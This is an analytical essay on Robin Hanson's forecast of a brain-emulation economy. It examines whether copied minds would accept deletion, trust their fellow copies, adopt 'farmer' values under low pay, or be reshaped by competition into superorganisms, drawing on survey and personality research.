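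| Share of people who accept deletion | Average productivity of the best 1,000, in standard deviations above the mean | Output, compared with the best 1,000 of all humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.3 | 100% |
| 13% | 5.0 | 96% |
| One in a thousand | 3.9 | 84% |
| One in a million | 1.6 | 57% |

If spurs halve the cost of work, even the workers in the bottom row would get about 15% more done per dollar than the best workers who refuse to make spurs. Spurs are only useful for short tasks, so people who refuse deletion could still dominate work that builds on months of learning.

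Employers can also test how a candidate responds to deletion without asking whether she agrees with Parfit about personal identity. They can run a copy of her, give it a day's work, tell it that it will be deleted at the end of the day, and watch how it behaves. If the copy works calmly to the end, another copy from the same saved state will probably do the same with a similar task. The firm could then reuse that state thousands of times.

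An employer could use this test to find people who behave well as spurs, but wouldn't learn why they do. Some might share Parfit's view and think they are losing only an afternoon. Others might believe they are about to die and accept it for the sake of something they care about. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would give her life for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. He argues that groups of such copies could become superorganisms. Others might not care much about their own future. These people would behave very differently outside work. Someone like the soldier might refuse to be a spur for a company she despised, while someone indifferent to his own future might not bother to save for retirement. To predict such behavior, a forecaster would have to know which kind of person the employers had picked.

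### Would copies trust each other more than families do?

Copies that keep running have to get along with each other. Hanson predicts that emulations will trust the other copies in their clan more than we trust our families, or than identical twins trust each other. He therefore expects each clan to manage money, bargain over wages, take part in politics and accept legal liability as a unit.

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies we can study, and they seem to cooperate unusually well. In 1984 the psychologist Nancy Segal asked pairs of young twins to complete a puzzle together. Of the 34 identical pairs, 94% finished it, compared with 46% of the 13 fraternal pairs. In 1999 she and Scott Hershberger had about a hundred pairs of twins play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical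 twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins.

These results support the direction of Hanson's claim, but thirteen fraternal pairs is a very small sample, and the difference has other possible explanations. Identical twins often spend more time together than fraternal twins do, and children who think alike may find it easier to share a puzzle even if they like each other no better.

Twins are also much less alike than copies. In 2008 David Cesarini and colleagues had several hundred pairs of Swedish and American twins play a game where they could entrust money to a stranger. Genes explained only an estimated 10 to 20% of the differences in how much people trusted. Copies share their genes, their upbringing and every memory up to the split, so each knows the other's secrets and how she behaved when last tempted. Hanson adds that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds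 by putting matching brain areas into matching states, which would presumably be easiest between copies.

All this should make trust within a clan more accurate, but not necessarily higher. If Nadia knows that she once cheated a business partner and would do it again, she has good reason not to go into business with a copy of herself. Hanson's prediction is more plausible for clans that have survived competition, because a clan whose members can't trust each other would spend a lot on guards and contracts.

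A person could also try to make her copies loyal to each other before creating them. Shulman gives the example of someone, A, who creates two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B later gets a chance to gain $60 by costing C $100, she will take it if she cares only about herself, but A would count the result as a $40 loss. A therefore has a selfish reason to want B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves, and might train or alter herself before the split so that they do. Human parents also want their children to get along, but they can't ensure this before the children exist.

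Large clans would have problems that twins don't. A twin would notice if the other stole $100,000 from their joint savings, but if one member stole that much from a clan of 100,000, each of the others would lose only about a dollar and might not notice. Copies may also have claims on the same people and possessions. Chalmers suggests that if Dave is uploaded and the biological Dave survives, it is natural to think that the biological one keeps Dave's friends and belongings. That wouldn't settle a dispute between two emulated Nadias who both remember marrying the same man, since neither is biological. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together for common jobs, which would partly avoid this problem because a copied worker could bring copies of the people she is close to.

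Twins can also go into different trades, whereas copies of one person are usually best at the same job. Suppose an insurer that employs 100,000 copies of Ben decides to keep only 90,000. A Ben can process claims for 5 cents each, and the next best clan, Carol's, charges 5.3 cents. If the Bens agree not to undercut each other, they can charge just under 5.3 cents and share the profit. But a Ben about to lose his job could offer to do it for 5.1 cents, and he knows every other Ben has thought of this too.

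Hanson expects clans to avoid such competition between members to stay united. Before he was copied, Ben would probably agree to a rule against undercutting, perhaps with a lottery for the jobs and compensation for the losers, because he wouldn't yet know which copy he would be. The 10,000 who lost the lottery would then have a good reason to break the rule, so the clan would need to enforce it, for example by holding back the savings of any member who cut his price.

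## Would low wages and a new culture change what emulations value?

If a clan punishes undercutting for a subjective century, its members may come to think that undercutting is wrong as well as risky. Hanson expects much of an emulation's moral outlook to change in a similar way. He predicts that emulations would be more conservative than people in rich countries are now, with values closer to those of subsistence farmers, because they would be poor. Living on low pay could be enough to cause this change in a perfect copy of a liberal professional, even without any tweaks or a skewed choice of founders.

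### Foragers, farmers and the rich

Hanson described the two outlooks in a 2010 Overcoming Bias post, *Two Types of People*. Foragers work fewer hours and spend more time on music, dance and stories. They share, dislike boasting and domination, and give everyone a voice in group decisions. Farmers work longer at duller tasks and are more faithful to their spouses. They care more about honour and shame, believe in powerful gods who punish wrongdoing, and accept having masters above them and slaves below them.

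Hanson thinks farming societies had to push people into behaviour that felt unnatural, because humans evolved as foragers and have had only about ten thousand years to adapt to farming. In *Fear Made Farmers*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that these societies did it through fear of angry gods and of ostracism, which could easily kill a family with nothing to spare. Rich people have less to fear, so they go back to what feels natural. The main exception is work, where people in rich countries accept more orders and ranking than most farmers would have.

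Hanson expects the old pressures to return because easy copying would push pay down towards subsistence. He thinks emulations would value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than we do, and sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety less. However, he expects attitudes to sex to stay more like those of foragers.

In Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson points to survey research in which the same people change their values as they get richer. He concludes that human values depend on wealth, and doesn't think that the industrial era changed them by selection. If he is right, the values of a faithful brain copy would also depend on wealth. The copy could start out as tolerant as its original and become much less so after twenty years of low pay, without any fault in the emulation.

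The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that each way of getting energy rewards particular values. Large farming societies rewarded people who valued hierarchy, and fossil-fuel societies reward people who value equality and avoid violence. On this account, a society of emulations would reward whatever values suited it, and farmers would be no better a guide to its values than foragers. Hanson partly agrees in *Forage vs Farm Future*, on Overcoming Bias. He says neither outlook would be ideal for such a world, but farmers at least found ways to get people to do strange new things quickly. Emulations could reuse religion, honour and politeness without the farmer's love of land. He suggests that religious emulations might accept deletion more easily, though a commenter replies that they might worry about damnation.

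### How much of this is established?

Farming does seem to mean more work. In 2019 Mark Dyble and colleagues reported on the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still forage while others have taken up farming. Those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who mainly foraged.

It is less clear that poverty made farmers accept hierarchy. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America lived well on huge salmon runs, and several of their societies had hereditary nobles and slaves. Permanent villages and stores of food worth guarding may explain such hierarchies better than fear of hunger does. Hanson himself raises a related problem in *My Political Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, where he asks why rich farmers didn't use their wealth to become "hyper-farmers" instead of drifting back towards forager ways.

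The difference between rich and poor countries today is much better documented. In 2009 Gallup asked people in 114 countries whether religion was an important part of their daily lives.

| Country's income per person | Median share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 | 95% |
| $2,001 to $5,000 | 92% |
| $5,001 to $12,500 | 82% |
| $12,501 to $25,000 | 70% |
| Over $25,000 | 47% |

There were exceptions, such as the United States, where 65% said yes.

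The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, covers a wider range of attitudes. Inglehart and Welzel (2011), in *Exploring the Unknown*, use it to compare 80 societies. They contrast "survival values", which put economic and physical security first, with "self-expression values", which emphasize quality of life more. Where survival values are strong, people are more likely to say children should learn hard work rather than imagination or tolerance. They also report worse health, less happiness and less trust in others.

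Hanson's forecast includes only some of these traits. His emulations work hard and respect hierarchy, but they are happy and trusting, and they feel healthy. He gives separate reasons for these differences, such as the emulations' age and comfortable virtual homes. But if those conditions can let emulations work hard without being distrustful, they might also let them do so without being religious.

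It is harder to show that wealth causes the difference. *Cultures and Persons* describes how Christian Welzel compared changes in wealth and values across 49 nations. Countries that got richer moved further towards "emancipative" values such as personal choice, but countries whose values changed also got richer. Welzel had to extrapolate people's values for some periods without surveys.

Asia is a difficult case for the theory. Income per person in China has risen more than tenfold since 1990, and several of its neighbours have also become much richer. Yet *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that emancipative values rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed stable across Asian and African countries. This result covers only the seven values on which countries had diverged most, so it probably exaggerates the contrast. By Welzel's broader measure, emancipative values rose in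 almost every nation he studied, though more slowly in traditional economies than in knowledge economies. Most emulations would have office jobs, which might favour liberal values among them.

Even if wealth changes values, losing it might not reverse every change. *Human Values and Modernization* summarises the standard theory that industrialisation first replaces religious values with secular ones, and affluence later encourages self-expression. Emulations would lose their affluence but still live in an industrial society. On this theory, low pay might make them care less about self-expression without making them more religious.

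### Rich countries and rich people

Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He says that rich people and societies are more socially liberal but more economically conservative, as those terms are usually defined. Hanson replies that he had just cited strong correlations between the wealth and culture of *nations*, and had explained what he meant by conservatism. In his rejoinder, Caplan complains that most readers will still take the word in its ordinary sense.

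Caplan is right about the word "conservative". In 2014 Ariel Malka and colleagues analysed survey data from 51 nations and found that people who valued conformity, security and tradition tended to be right-wing on cultural issues but left-wing on economic ones. A reader who expects emulations to be conservative in the American sense might predict that they would oppose welfare payments, but that doesn't follow from Hanson's theory.

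Wealth and values can be strongly correlated across nations without being correlated among the people within each one. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in Northland and $3,000 in Southland, and that 20% of people in Northland and 80% in Southland think obedience is the most important thing a child can learn. Within each country, however, the rich and the poor are equally likely to think so. This could happen if people's values depend on things they share with everyone around them, such as schools, courts and television, rather than on their own pay.

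The two correlations can even have opposite signs. George W. Bush won the 15 poorest American states in 2004, but in exit polls he won only 36% of voters with incomes below $15,000, compared with 63% of those above $200,000.

Caplan's objection therefore doesn't refute Hanson, who is predicting the average values of a society whose members are nearly all poor. Hanson says that being rich is not the main reason why individuals are liberal. But rich countries have rich inhabitants, good schools and little violence, so we can't learn which of these shapes values by comparing countries. This matters for his forecast because emulations would be poor individuals in a productive, orderly and highly skilled society. Hanson is right to compare them to farmers if values depend on a person's own pay, but they might be more like the Swiss if values depend on shared conditions.

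Studies of people whose income changed by chance can isolate the effect of their own money, and they give Hanson little support on matters other than work. If money made people more like foragers, lottery winners should become keener on sharing. In 2006 Daniel Doherty and colleagues surveyed 342 American winners and found that those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and somewhat less keen on redistribution, but didn't differ on broader questions about inequality or the role of government. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found in 2014 that British winners became more likely to support the right and to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

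In a more recent American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues reported in 2024 that the extra money had little effect on political attitudes. These studies mostly covered politics, so they provide little evidence about honour or faith. The participants also gained money rather than losing it, and they were adults, whose values may already have been fairly settled.

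### Long hours without a love of work

People in poor countries work longer hours. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos compared 49 countries in 2018 and found that the average adult, counting those without a job, works about 28 hours a week in poor countries and 19 in rich ones. Within most countries, workers with higher hourly wages work fewer hours, but in the richest countries they work at least as many hours as lower-paid workers.

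People work less when they have money of their own. In a 2017 study of Swedish lottery players, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,100 less each year. The Americans who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group. Both effects are in the direction Hanson expects, but they are small.

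Research on England suggests that poverty may explain why some labourers worked long hours in the early nineteenth century, but not why others did. In 2011 Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf calculated how many days a year a labourer would have had to work to buy a fixed basket of basic goods, and compared this with estimates of the days people worked. Hardship could explain the periods when farm labourers worked more, because the basket had become harder to afford. Urban labourers increasingly worked more days than they needed to buy the basket, perhaps because they wanted to buy new things.

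Emulations would be more like the farm labourers. Suppose running an emulation costs $1 per subjective hour, whether it is working, resting or asleep. It needs $24 per subjective day, so the number of hours it must work depends on its hourly pay.

| Pay per hour of work | Hours of work needed per day |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 16 |
| $2 | 12 |
| $3 | 8 |
| $4 | 6 |

At $2 an hour, an emulation has to work the 12 hours a day that Hanson predicts, whether it loves the job or would rather play the piano. At $1.50, it has to work 16 hours, which leaves 8 for sleep and none for anything else. We can therefore predict long hours without predicting any change in values, and 12-hour days wouldn't show that emulations had become more like farmers.

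### Which part of poverty changes people?

Hanson's emulations would be poor, but in a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. Since most of the emulations around them would be poor too, they would also avoid much of the shame of low status. This is hard to reconcile with *Fear Made Farmers*. If the threat of hunger and early death gave farmers their values, Hanson is expecting emulations to share those values without facing that threat.

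There is good evidence that danger matters. According to the psychologist Michele Gelfand (2021), societies that face more ecological and human threats have stronger norms and punish deviance more, and their citizens report more caution and self-control. In 2019 Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied 1,709 people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan, and found that those with more exposure to war were more likely to take part in religious groups, even years later. Also in 2019, Jeanet Bentzen found that people become more religious after an earthquake strikes nearby. The people in these studies had reason to fear for their lives, and had not simply become poorer.

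Some of the evidence Hanson cites has not held up well. He relies on experiments in which people who had been thinking about death defended their culture's norms more strongly, but in 2022 a group of 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants could not reproduce one of the classic results. He also cites a 2008 study in which people who reacted more strongly to sudden noises and threatening pictures were more conservative. Bert Bakker and colleagues repeated it with a larger sample in 2020 and found no such link. The evidence for the effects of war and earthquakes doesn't depend on these experiments, but we should be less confident that a faint, unconscious fear of death would be enough to make someone adopt a farmer's values.

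If material insecurity is what makes poor societies traditional, emulations in comfortable virtual homes, with backups and no diseases, would have little reason to change. They would work long hours because they had to, but otherwise remain much like the people they were copied from. In a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson revised his theory to say that people shift towards forager behaviour as their surroundings become richer *and safer*. The revision makes this outcome more likely, because his emulations would be poorer than we are but safer in most respects.

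But they might not *feel* safe. An emulation that loses its job can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson expects slow retirement to be cheap, so the emulation could keep running slowly, but it would drop out of the lives of everyone it knew. Ostracism could also be more frightening than it is for us, because a worker rejected by her team and clan would compete for jobs against millions of copies of people with clean records. So the farmer forecast depends partly on how secure retirement is. It would be stronger in Caplan's scenario, where owners threaten their slaves with terrible pain.

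Suppose instead that people change because of pressure to work. Someone who has to work twelve hours a day may find it easier if she regards hard work as a duty and idleness as a sin. Her employer and her clan would encourage this belief. In Overcoming Bias' *Forager, Farmer Morals*, Hanson describes farmers' morality similarly, as extra rules against temptations such as laziness, drugs and expensive luxuries. Emulations would face similar temptations and have equally little money to spare.

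| | If material insecurity changes values | If pressure to work does |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Long hours, for the money | Long hours, as a duty |
| Hierarchy | Accepted in the office but resented elsewhere | Accepted more widely |
| Religion | About as common as among the people scanned | More common where it helps people keep working |
| Leisure and variety | Wanted but unaffordable | Less wanted |

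Pressure to work would explain more of the changes Hanson predicts, but there is less evidence for it. South Koreans work some of the longest hours in the rich world, yet the share who told Gallup Korea that they had a religion fell from 54% in 2004 to 40% in 2021. Hours also fell over that period, so this is not a clean test, but long hours don't have to keep a country religious. Hanson himself describes modern office workers as accepting detailed orders and constant ranking. If people can do that from nine to five and then go home to a liberal private life, emulations might manage it too, even with a longer working day.

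Emulations would probably be disciplined and admire hard work, but there is little reason to expect them to share the rest of the farmer's outlook unless they also lived in fear.

### Emulations that grew up as humans

Low pay might also come too late to change some emulations' values. According to *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007), people's values depend most on whether they *grow up* feeling that survival is precarious or taking it for granted. If the professionals in the first scans grew up in comfort, they would bring that outlook into the emulation economy.

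Joseph Henrich's *WEIRD Psychology* describes people raised in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies as more individualistic and less willing to conform than most people who have ever lived. An emulation of an engineer from Stockholm would start out with these traits, while one of an engineer from a village in Pakistan might already be close to the values Hanson forecasts. In the first years of the era, the home countries of the people scanned could therefore affect emulations' values more than wages do.

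Adults do change, though slowly. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that after reunification, East Germans favoured state support much more than West Germans did. They estimated that the gap would take 20 to 40 years to close. About two thirds of the convergence came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. If emulations changed their minds at the same rate but nobody replaced them, a gap like this would take 30 to 60 subjective years to close, or 11 to 22 days at a thousand times human speed. The era would be long enough for scanned adults to adapt if values such as faith and tolerance change as fast as opinions about the state.

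Low wages and a new culture could change the values only of emulations that keep running. A spur, or short-lived copy, doesn't live long enough for poverty to change its outlook. If an insurer saves Ben on his first day and starts a new copy from that save every morning for a subjective century, each copy starts with the values of someone who has never been poor for longer than a day. The copies' starting outlook would stay the same until the firm saved a newer version. The original who manages the spurs might meanwhile have become devout and deferential, and could find their values rather shocking.

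### Emulations raised among emulations

Hanson expects later scans to be of young humans, who can learn more, and some emulations would spend their childhood in the new society. We know less about what those emulations would value, because they would learn their values from a culture nobody has observed.

Human values can persist even when circumstances change greatly. In 2009, Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli found that American-born daughters of immigrants worked more if women had commonly worked in their parents' home country in 1950. These women all lived under American laws and in American labour markets, so differences in wages or jobs are unlikely to explain the result. Bentzen similarly found that the children of immigrants from earthquake-prone places are more religious than other immigrants' children. *Determinants of social norms II* surveys evidence that religion and family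 structure help shape a society's norms, and notes that both barely change over time.

Emulations could inherit religion in this way, but not much of human family life. Hanson thinks children would be rare, and that many would be like celebrities because so many future copies would know the details of their lives. Suppose raising one child costs $10 million and a firm later runs a million copies of her. Her childhood adds only $10 to the cost of each copy. Her guardians could afford excellent teachers, plenty of friends and complete security, even though her adult copies would earn little more than their running costs. If Inglehart is right, she should grow up with the values of people in rich countries.

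Her guardians would also want a productive adult, and the evidence suggests that hardship would not produce one, though they might expect it to. Randall Akee and colleagues found that children in Eastern Cherokee households became more conscientious and agreeable after a casino began paying each adult in the tribe about $4,000 a year. If comfort has the same effect on an emulated child, her guardians would not need to make her poor. They could teach her to work hard without teaching her to be afraid, and she might never acquire the other values that Hanson associates with farmers.

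They might not get the values they intended, though. The founders of Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements with shared property, had children sleep in communal houses, partly so that they would grow up loyal to the group. Many of those children later wanted their own sons and daughters to sleep at home, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up the practice. An emulated child could learn from a hundred older copies of herself, who remember being her age and know which arguments once persuaded them. This might pass values on more faithfully than any human family can, or she might see how the copies turned out and decide she doesn't want to be like them.

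## How far would competition change emulations' values over time?

Adults keep changing, so a girl who rejects her older copies' views at sixteen may share them at sixty, and an emulation has far more than sixty years in which to change. Competition then influences which changes spread, because copies whose new outlook suits employers will supply more of the later workers than other copies.

### How much does one mind change?

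Researchers have rarely followed the same adults' values for more than a few years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys that followed people for longer. One questioned 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when they were about 28, until 2017. People's scores on a group of values in one round correlated at 0.48 to 0.69 with their scores in the next, three and a half years later. Over the 18 years, the importance they gave to social order, politeness and tradition rose by about 0.4 standard deviations.

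The other survey covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though most took part for only some of that time. As the group aged from about 21 to 45, travel and fulfilling one's potential became less important to them, by about 0.7 standard deviations. A happy relationship and having children became more important, by about 0.6. That may only show that many of them had become parents.

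Some of the movement is also noise, since each score comes from two or three questions. Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute over 40% of the variation in the activists' answers to change within individuals, but steady trends over time explained only about 3 to 6% of it. There is little else to check these results against. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that covered a large part of adult life.

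There is much more data on personality. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The table shows how the averages changed between the ages of 15 and 90.

| | Change from age 15 to 90, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 |
| Openness | −0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 |
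| Agreeableness | +0.22 |
| Importance of religion | +0.35 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 |

These averages miss any change in which some people become kinder and others colder, so researchers also have to compare individuals. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at about 14. At 77, the participants rated themselves, and so did someone who knew them well. In simple comparisons, none of the six characteristics showed a significant correlation between the two ages. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that teachers and friends may judge by different standards, they found some continuity in how stable people's moods were.

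Adults' personalities are more stable than teenagers'. Harris and colleagues cite a study of 99 men who took the same personality test at about 47 and again at 77. Their scores at the two ages had correlations between 0.28 and 0.74. But Harris and colleagues also cite a study of Harvard alumni at about 22 and 67, in which the correlations were only 0.19 for extraversion, 0.20 for neuroticism and 0.38 for openness.

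### Why a human lifetime is too short to tell

Emulations would change for somewhat different reasons than these people. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of change in adults: events such as wars and economic crises, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. Emulations would experience many events of the first kind. But they need not have ageing bodies, and most would never raise a child, so they might miss some of the changes that make older humans more attached to family and tradition.

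The bigger problem is that the alumni data, which cover 45 years, fit very different long-run patterns equally well. The correlation for openness, 0.38 after 45 years, might keep shrinking by the same fraction every 45 years, to 0.12 after a century and 0.002 after three centuries. Or genes and early childhood might keep pulling people back, so that the correlation levels off at 0.35.

At a thousand times human speed, an emulation lives through 300 subjective years in under four months. If the first pattern holds, a copy of Ben that old would be no more like the scanned Ben than a stranger is, at least in openness. If the second holds, he would resemble the scanned Ben about as much as the alumni at 67 resembled themselves at 22. Few working emulations may reach that age, though. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so employers would keep going back to younger saved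 copies.

### Could competition remove what we value?

Change of this kind has no particular direction. If 100,000 copies of Ben change independently over a century, some will become more devout and others less, and their average devoutness may hardly change. But employers can then choose which Ben to copy for the next 100,000.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 report on emulation, argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition of this sort could eventually remove most of what we value in minds. In the first of two scenarios he describes, uploaded minds start to buy mental functions instead of performing them themselves. An emulation that rents a better arithmetic module outcompetes one that does its own sums, and the same may later be true of planning. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with each other, with no one conscious left.

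In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but stop doing anything that gives them no competitive advantage. He suggests that activities such as humour, music and dancing helped our ancestors partly because they were hard to fake, and so showed potential mates and allies how capable someone was. If minds find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, they may no longer have a competitive reason to do these things.

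The first scenario requires engineers to cut minds into parts that work separately, and Hanson's comparison of the brain to tangled old software gives some reason to doubt that they could. The second requires only that music takes time and earns nothing. Bostrom presents both as possibilities rather than forecasts, mainly to show that competition has no built-in tendency to produce minds worth having, and that our good luck so far doesn't prove otherwise. He thinks lasting protection would require a "singleton", a single authority at the top level, which could be a democratic world government if it were strong enough to stop the most competitive minds from crowding out the rest.

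Salamon discusses the same worry, that job skills could be separated from everything that normally accompanies them, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She doesn't think a world of emulations would be stable in any case, since researchers running at high speed could soon design other kinds of artificial intelligence. But she points out that an operator can reload a saved mind whenever it starts to feel differently. Competition between emulations might therefore stop some values from changing at all.

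### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Shulman made the fullest case in 2010 that competition would change emulations' values. He expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

He argues first that emulations that don't mind deletion would be more productive. Such an emulation can do each short task as a fresh copy, as spurs do. Its clan could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best, delete the others and start again from the survivor. Some of these methods would work on anyone, but the more they depended on the quirks of the person the clan was copied from, the further ahead the clan would get, because rivals could not use them.

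Copies of an emulation would normally diverge over time, as the 100,000 Bens do. A clan can keep its copies loyal by saving one version, testing its motives in staged situations, copying workers from it, and deleting each copy before it has had time to change. All the clan's workers then want the same things and can keep agreements without a court to enforce them.

They could, for instance, agree to limit how many copies they make. Suppose that training raises Ben's output from 20 claims an hour to 22. If the improved Bens copy themselves without limit, they will soon push the price of processing a claim from 5 cents down to about 4.5, and be no better off. If they limit their numbers, they can keep charging 5 cents and spend the extra 10 cents an hour on more experiments.

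Markets would reward all of this. Once pay barely covers the cost of hardware, even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid the others for computers. Emulations who live on their wages would then be unable to afford to keep running, even if they wanted to. A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks that with economies doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon overpower one that didn't.

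Superorganisms might also take more risks in war. Shulman imagines two powers, one of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware and would consider the losses no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. He concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some global authority prevented it.

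In the Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared these groups to social insects and multicellular life. The comparison to multicellular life is close. The cells of a human body descend from one fertilised egg, and many of them die for the good of the whole. Each generation starts again from a single cell, which limits how far the cells' interests can diverge. Restarting a clan every day from one saved mind limits how far its members' values can diverge in much the same way.

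### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman supposes. He points out that organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If sharing values were easy and useful at every scale, we would expect larger groups to do it more than they do.

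Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which a large system could copy into all its parts with almost no effort. But in a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Human minds have also evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams. Hanson thinks that making them even better suited to such teams would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

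His more specific objection is that if a clan allows only short-lived copies of one central mind, that mind can't specialise and has to be good at everything. Copies that spent years on different subjects, such as tax law and bridges, would each be better at their own subject, but there may be no easy way to merge them afterwards.

Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts would achieve most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. Before copying, an emulation could agree that each copy starts life with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he expects that producing this willingness would take much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against other clans, and applying the same rules inside a clan would require little more.

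He concedes that where many workers do the same range of tasks, they will naturally all be copies of one intensively trained emulation and will find it a bit easier to coordinate. But he sees no reason why this should extend to much larger groups.

### How much of the argument survives?

The objection about specialisation is weaker than it looks, because in Shulman's proposal a clan can save a new version after training. A clan with 100,000 copies in each of 1,000 trades would need 1,000 saved versions, so it would have to check the loyalties of 1,000 minds rather than 100 million. If an emulation costs $1 per subjective hour and each version needs five years of training, the training costs about $44,000 per version, or 44 cents per copy. When a trade changes, the clan can go back to the untrained original and train that for the new work, which avoids decades of drift.

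The 1,000 versions would still have spent five years apart, and the German activists' answers shifted noticeably in less time. The clan would also struggle to fill jobs in which workers are valued for their experience. Five years of retraining can't give a beginner the contacts a manager has built over eighty years. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for the people who would run the clan, whose loyalties matter most.

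Contracts are a good substitute for some kinds of loyalty. A copy's agreement to end is easy to enforce, because an operator can delete the copy even if it changes its mind. It is harder to write a contract that makes a copy care about the quality of its work in its final hour. Neither contracts nor loyalty does much about theft by outsiders. If a rival steals the improved version of Ben, the clan will still need a court, however loyal the other Bens are to each other.

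The war example is weaker than Shulman suggests. A self-concerned emulation with a backup out of range of the retaliation could also return, missing only the time since its last save. Whether it would find that acceptable depends on its view of survival, on which philosophers disagree, but the two populations would differ less starkly than in his example. Shared values also aren't enough to make people bold. As a commenter on Hanson's post points out, emulations who all believed that the individual comes first would share a value but make a very poor superorganism.

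Shulman makes a good case that workers willing to be replaced would do much of the short, standard work. Hanson's scenario also needs such workers, because it includes so many spurs. The case that a single clan would expand beyond its trade and take over a country or the world is much weaker, because it depends on how large the clan's advantages are and how quickly it could use them to gain control of hardware.

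### Slow and sudden replacement

Two made-up cases show how much difference this can make. In the first, each lineage owns its computers and spends its profits on building more. One lineage doubles its numbers every month, about as fast as the economy grows in Hanson's scenario, and another grows somewhat faster. The table compares the two after 24 months, roughly the length of the era.

| How much faster the second lineage grows | Change in the ratio between them | Second lineage's share, if it began at 1% |
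|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3-fold | 2% |
| 10% | 5.3-fold | 5% |
| 20% | 28-fold | 22% |
| 50% | about 4,000-fold | 98% |

A 5% advantage changes the mix of values very little, because the 2,000 subjective years the emulations live through contain only 24 economic doublings. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences about 83 years between doublings, compared with about 20 for humans. That leaves a lot of time for emulations to change their minds through argument, fashion or boredom before differences in growth have much effect on which lineages are common.

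In the second case, everyone rents their hardware by the hour, and the best workers earn just enough to pay the rent. Ben and Carol are now equally quick, but Carol spends three minutes of every hour chatting with colleagues, so she processes 19 claims an hour while he processes 20. At 5 cents a claim, Ben earns $1, which is exactly his rent for the hour. Carol earns 95 cents, so she can't cover her rent.

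If a Carol has $1,000 in savings, she can cover the shortfall for 20,000 hours, which is more than two years of her life but only 20 hours by a human clock. The Bens don't have to wait for factories, because new copies can load onto the machines that the Carols give up. The Carols are therefore gone in a day, although the same 5% made almost no difference in the first case.

Most of this comes from who owns the hardware. Suppose that 80 cents of the $1 is rent and 20 cents is for energy and services. If both clans own their machines, the Carols earn 95 cents, pay 20 and have 75 left to invest, while the Bens have 80. The Carols then grow about 6% more slowly, and over 24 months the Bens outgrow them by a factor of less than three. If Carol's clan had bought its computers early, her fondness for conversation would survive the whole era.

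How close pay is to running costs also matters. If Ben earned even $2 an hour, well within Hanson's range for wages, Carol would earn $1.90 and could go on chatting. She could also go on if she were the best in some other trade or had clients who would pay to talk to her. A government could also keep workers like Carol going by topping up their pay. If they were 10% of all workers, a tax of about 0.6% on everyone else would cover it.

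But Carol could stop chatting and still value it. Competition acts on what she does, so it removes the value only if she can't help acting on it or if it fades from disuse. A clan that saved all its conversation for retirement could work as hard as the Bens, and a visitor couldn't tell whether the workers had stopped caring about each other or were waiting. This limits Bostrom's argument, because a patient mind can value music a great deal and put off listening to it, though it has to do so for as long as the competition lasts.

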